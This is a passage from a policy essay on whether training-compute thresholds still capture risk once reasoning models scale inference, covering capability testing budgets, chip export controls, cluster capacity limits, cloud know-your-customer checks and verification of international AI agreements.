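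Caparelli Piochi's poster makes a more modest proposal, that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to the model. Providers could do this easily, but it would miss much of the inference that matters. A user could make 1,000 ordinary calls and choose the best answer, as OpenAI did with o1, and according to the poster, one agent task can involve hundreds of calls. People who download a model's weights can ignore the limit.

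### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 FLOP pre-training threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them use a lot of inference. The lower threshold would cover both R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Results from Wang and colleagues support the distinction, since models without such post-training performed worse than the reasoning models even with many extra attempts.

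Ord himself objects that the rule would be more complicated and less clear. A regulator would have to define which post-training counts. Reasoning training can also take little compute, and someone other than the original developer can do it, as with the Llama model trained on R1's outputs. The European guidelines don't normally cover modifications that use less than a third of the original training compute, so such training could make an exempt model much more capable without anyone becoming responsible for it.

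Heim and Koessler also raise a simpler option, which is to lower the threshold for all models. In a paper with the Institute for Law and AI, Heim calls this a safety buffer and says that improvements after training can be worth 5 to 30 times more training compute. With a 30-fold buffer, a regulator that wanted to catch everything equivalent to 10^26 FLOP would need a threshold of about 3 × 10^24, just below R1's training compute. The same buffer would lower the European threshold from 10^25 to about 3 × 10^23.

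Either option would cover many more developers. At the price Heim and Koessler used, 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, which a start-up or a university could afford. Heim's paper with the Institute for Law and AI says that more than 200 models had already passed 10^23 FLOP. It also says that a threshold below the frontier wasn't justified at the time, because smaller general-purpose models hadn't posed extreme risks.

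European experts have pushed in the opposite direction. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to comply with the AI Act. In a statement published with the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers models with systemic risk, the independent experts who led the drafting say they assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They warn that the 10^25 FLOP threshold may soon include hundreds of models, and ask the European Commission to update it or find other ways to focus on the most advanced ones.

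A lower threshold could still work if it triggered only light duties, such as reporting the model and running a few automated tests. Applying the full European duties to every model above 10^24 FLOP would be excessive.

### Testing with a larger budget

The most promising repair is to keep the threshold as it is and improve the capability evaluations that follow it. Ord says evaluators should assume that users will spend a lot on inference, because a quick answer doesn't show what the model can do with more time.

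AISI's results show that testing a model with a small token budget can understate its abilities. One recent model could usually complete cybersecurity tasks that take a person about 40 minutes when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that take about four hours when given 50 million. In a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one beyond which extra tokens don't help a model solve harder tasks.

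Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers test for dangerous capabilities at the largest inference budget they offer. This is a reasonable minimum, but an amount of inference that few people can afford at release may soon be cheap. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of AI benchmarks falls by a factor of 73 a year, or 27 without an outlying group of results. At the lower rate, a score that costs $27,000 to reach today would cost $1,000 a year later, partly because newer models are more efficient. Tests should therefore use more inference than most customers can afford when the model comes out.

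The Code of Practice already partly does this. According to the European Commission's chapter, providers should consider the computing resources they can reasonably foresee being available at inference when they assess risks. They also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, and can use an increase in inference compute as one of the triggers for these tests.

Under the Code, providers should use methods that bring out as much of the model's ability as possible in full evaluations. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the standard as matching both the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it, for example by adjusting inference compute. A provider that expects a well-funded attacker should therefore test with a much larger compute budget than an ordinary customer's. Outside evaluators should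 get compute budgets too, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

Providers can comply with the Act in another way, so Ord slightly overstates the Code's force when he describes it as requiring developers to account for inference compute. It is also unclear how much inference will be enough in practice. The Future of Life Institute's examples include tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that allow five attempts, far fewer than the 1,000 OpenAI used for o1's best mathematics score.

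Better evaluations can't fully replace the threshold, because they don't help with models that nobody has to test. The European Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP depends on evidence of what the model can do. For a model like R1, that evidence would have to come from voluntary tests by the developer or from outsiders such as AISI. Ord notes that California's SB 53 doesn't allow a capability-based threshold, so a model below 10^26 FLOP stays outside its frontier rules regardless of its test results.

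## Heim on reasoning models and on governing the capacity to run AI

Governments can also regulate the chips that run AI models, regardless of how much computation was used to train the models. Heim's comments on reasoning models mostly concern one such policy, the US controls that keep advanced AI chips from China. Heim made these comments while at RAND, in the year after the paper with Koessler.

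### Longer answers need more chips

At the end of 2024, Heim discussed reasoning models with Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, in *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. The interview was for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. "Test-time compute" is another name for inference compute. Heim said inference scaling and pre-training "coexist". Larger models already tended to do better at step-by-step reasoning, so Heim expected this to continue, perhaps up to some ceiling. Ruiloba Portilla's later results fit this view, since models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

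Heim's defence of export controls begins with how long a model takes to answer. A model that needs ten seconds instead of one uses ten times as much chip time, which is then unavailable to other users. A country with few chips might still train a good model, but its developers could offer it to, say, 1 million people instead of 10 million. They would then earn less to spend on chips for the next model. They would also have fewer AI agents to help with research, since a company with ten times its competitor's compute has, in effect, ten times as many of these "employees".

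In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, some people concluded that export controls had failed. Heim and Huang replied in a post on Heim's blog that AI companies typically spent 60 to 80 per cent of their compute on deployment even before reasoning models, so controls can limit how widely China uses AI more easily than they can stop one training run. Later that year, Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compared China to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can make a flagship product but not many copies of it. Heim put American computing capacity at roughly ten times China's.

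The early evidence for a Chinese chip shortage was mixed. Miller pointed out in the interview that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, which suggests either that China had enough chips or that few customers wanted them. But Heim and Huang quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem had never been funding but the embargo on high-end chips.

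According to Heim, the controls also failed to stop TSMC from making about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, enough to match about a million Nvidia H100s. His argument therefore better describes what strict controls would do than what the actual controls had done by 2025. Heim also said that even strict controls would fail if a new kind of AI needed little compute.

### Why memory matters more for running a model

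In December 2024, the US government restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor in an AI chip. Heim told Miller that the restriction probably affects deployment more than training, although the official documents don't give that as the reason for it.

To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters of one byte each. A chip that reads 4 trillion bytes per second can read them all 80 times a second, so it can write at most 80 tokens per second for one user. The arithmetic for those tokens takes only 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a small part of what an AI chip can do. The chip can use more of its arithmetic capacity by writing tokens for several users each time it reads the parameters, but each user's text also takes up memory. In training, the chip processes many tokens at once, so its arithmetic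 speed is more often the limit.

Nvidia's H20 shows why this matters for export controls. Nvidia designed it to stay within the 2023 limits on arithmetic speed, which did not cover memory bandwidth. In August 2025, Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that the H20 is about seven times slower than the H100 at arithmetic but reads memory faster, at 4 trillion bytes per second. Huawei's Ascend 910C reads 3.2 trillion. Reasoning models had made the H20 more useful for answering users and for generating training data. Somala likewise argues in *Ban the H20* that the US focused its controls on training hardware and overlooked inference.

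The Trump administration banned H20 exports in April 2025, then decided to allow them for a 15 per cent fee. Heim wanted the ban, but he cared most about how many chips were sold. He saw selling China a few thousand H20s as very different from selling it a million, which Nvidia was projected to do. A million was five times the 200,000 chips that Huawei was expected to make in 2025.

The H20 is also a problem for any rule that measures capacity in FLOP/s. Such a rule counts an H20 as a seventh of an H100, although the H20 may generate tokens just as fast.

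### A defence of export controls, not of thresholds

In the interviews, Heim is more concerned with how much AI a country can run than with finding risky models. That is compatible with Heim's paper with Koessler, in which they advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. But a remark Heim made to Miller four months later fits badly with that advice. Heim expected the distinction between training and deployment to become "increasingly fuzzy", because developers use existing models to generate data and feedback for new ones.

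Export controls can still work when the line between training and inference blurs, because the same chips are used for both. But a regulator applying a training compute threshold has to decide which operations count toward it.

The success of export controls would also be weak evidence about thresholds, because the two policies address different dangers. Heim and Huang say a chip shortage could be a serious obstacle to mass surveillance but matters less for applications with a single user. Someone trying to design a weapon alone is one such user. A country with a tenth of America's chips could still build a model that helps such a person, and regulators would need some way to find it.

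Better algorithms keep lowering the cost of AI capabilities, so Heim and Huang describe export controls as a way to gain time. They want governments to use that time to build defences against harmful uses of AI.

### From reporting clusters to limiting them

Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters, equal to about 100,000 H100s. Heim and Koessler treat it as another type of compute threshold. The reporting requirement didn't limit the size of a cluster or what its owner could do with it, and it lapsed with the rest of the order in January 2025.

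The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued that same month, went further. As Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, it divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies had unrestricted access to AI chips, while China and other adversaries had no access. Each of the remaining countries could import about 50,000 H100s (roughly 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s) under ordinary licences. Orders of up to 1,700 H100s were exempt, and companies that met strict security requirements could get separate authorisation to build more. These companies had to account for their chips twice a year and allow inspections.

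The rule also controlled exports of unpublished model weights if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. It therefore used both a training threshold and a limit on capacity.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In November 2026, it formally withdrew most of the rule, including the control on model weights, and introduced a new limit on capacity. The Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls says the aim is to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Heim had pointed out in January 2025 that the Diffusion Rule left this gap open.

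According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the old reporting threshold. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

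The rule covers only foreign customers, so an American company can run any number of chips for its own use or for American customers. Heim and Huang expected the Diffusion Rule to close some gaps in export controls, but supporting limits on sales abroad doesn't imply supporting a general cap on how many FLOP/s a company may run. Heim doesn't argue for such a cap in these interviews and posts.

### Many small sites

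Ord expects inference-at-deployment to reduce the need for power-intensive data centres. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so developers prefer to keep them close together. Different users' questions are independent, so a company can answer them in different buildings or countries. Even repeated attempts at one problem can run separately until the company chooses the best one.

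This would have been an easy way around Executive Order 14110, which counted only machines in a single data centre with a fast network between them. A company with 50,000 H100s at each of ten sites would have had nothing to report, although the ten sites together could perform about 5 × 10^20 operations per second.

The November 2026 rule is harder to avoid because it adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. But a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres. That arrangement would work poorly for training a large model but could run many copies of a smaller one, so the rule may be better at preventing secret training than at limiting inference.

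### What a limit on speed would achieve

A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or 11.6 days, if it always ran at full speed, which no real cluster does.

If the cluster runs a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, every token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so the cluster can generate at most 500 million tokens per second. That is enough for 10 million copies of the model, each generating 50 tokens per second. The table shows what happens as tasks get longer.

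| Tokens per task | Tasks finished per second by the cluster | Time for one copy to finish a task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 20 seconds |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 33 minutes |
| 50 million | 10 | 11.6 days |

If each task takes 100 times more tokens, a given cluster completes 1 per cent as many tasks. Heim makes this point about longer answers, and it means a cap on FLOP/s would limit how much work AI can do and how quickly. A cap could matter a great deal for mass surveillance, or for a company that wants millions of agents to work on AI research.

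A cap on clusters would do much less to limit a single user who is willing to wait. AISI found that some cybersecurity tasks needed 50 million tokens, which takes 10^19 FLOP with this model. A single server with eight H100s, running at a tenth of its rated speed, could do that in about three and a half hours if the work consisted of many separate attempts. If each step depended on the one before, it would take 11.6 days at 50 tokens per second, and a bigger cluster wouldn't necessarily make it faster. No plausible cap would apply to a server that small.

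Running a server for longer can make up for limited hardware only up to a point. A task that needed 10^24 FLOP of inference would take the same server about 40 years, but the whole cluster could do it in under three hours if the work could run in parallel. So a cap could prevent the most extreme uses of inference while still letting a user apply thousands of times more compute than usual to one problem.

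Stolen models are a similar case. Ord argues that inference scaling makes securing a model's weights somewhat less important. That is true if a thief wants to run a large service, but a thief who wants the answer to one hard question may need only a server.

### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

When a cluster is reported, the government learns that it exists but not who is using it. Heim told Miller that governments need to find out where the chips are, who is using them, and what they are being used for. Cloud companies can help most with identifying users because they know their customers. Heim had made this argument at GovAI in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper he wrote with several colleagues.

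*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the four roles that Heim and colleagues propose for cloud companies: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules. Heim and Janet Egan also proposed that the US government require "know your customer" checks for advanced AI development, like those banks use to prevent money laundering.

Ansari thinks the same companies could help govern inference, but with different checks. A customer training a large model rents many chips for a long time and is easy to identify. Inference customers send huge numbers of small requests, often from automated programs, and someone with bad intentions can divide them among many accounts. To notice a dangerous use, a company might have to look at the requests themselves, which intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording how many chips they rented. People who run a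 downloaded model on their own hardware avoid the checks altogether.

Heim's proposal is therefore most useful for monitoring large customers. A cloud company could tell a regulator that one customer is running the equivalent of 10,000 H100s around the clock, but it would have little reason to notice the server in the example above.

### Rules that a state might break

Ansari also rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use. Ansari rates whether the technology exists and assesses separately whether it would withstand an attack, so a regulator couldn't necessarily rely on all fifteen today.

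The measures work much less well when someone tries to get around them. They work if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or moderate skill, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state could lie about which model it was using or interfere with the software that reports on the model. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model, though it doesn't affect controls that a cloud platform applies from outside.

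The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five and rated the other two slightly more cautiously. Ansari also goes too far in saying that the EU AI Act doesn't address inference, since the EU's count of training compute includes the generation of synthetic data. But the finding about states doesn't depend on small differences in the ratings, because a government that owns the chips, runs the model and controls the records can defeat any check that relies on its honesty.

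In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), including Heim, consider how rival states could verify each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months, whether for training or deployment. They leave open which rules the states should agree on.

One of their methods combines power meters with a small computing cluster that both sides trust. A state declares what its data centre has been doing, and inspectors repeat part of the work on the trusted cluster to see whether the results match. They also use the power readings to estimate how much computation took place. If the declared work accounts for only half of it, the state has to explain the rest. Inference is harder to check this way because a model can give slightly different outputs when it runs twice on the same input. The paper discusses ways to control this variation.

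Baker and colleagues propose six such layers of verification. These include security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and three layers that rely on people, namely whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but that states could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though how well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.
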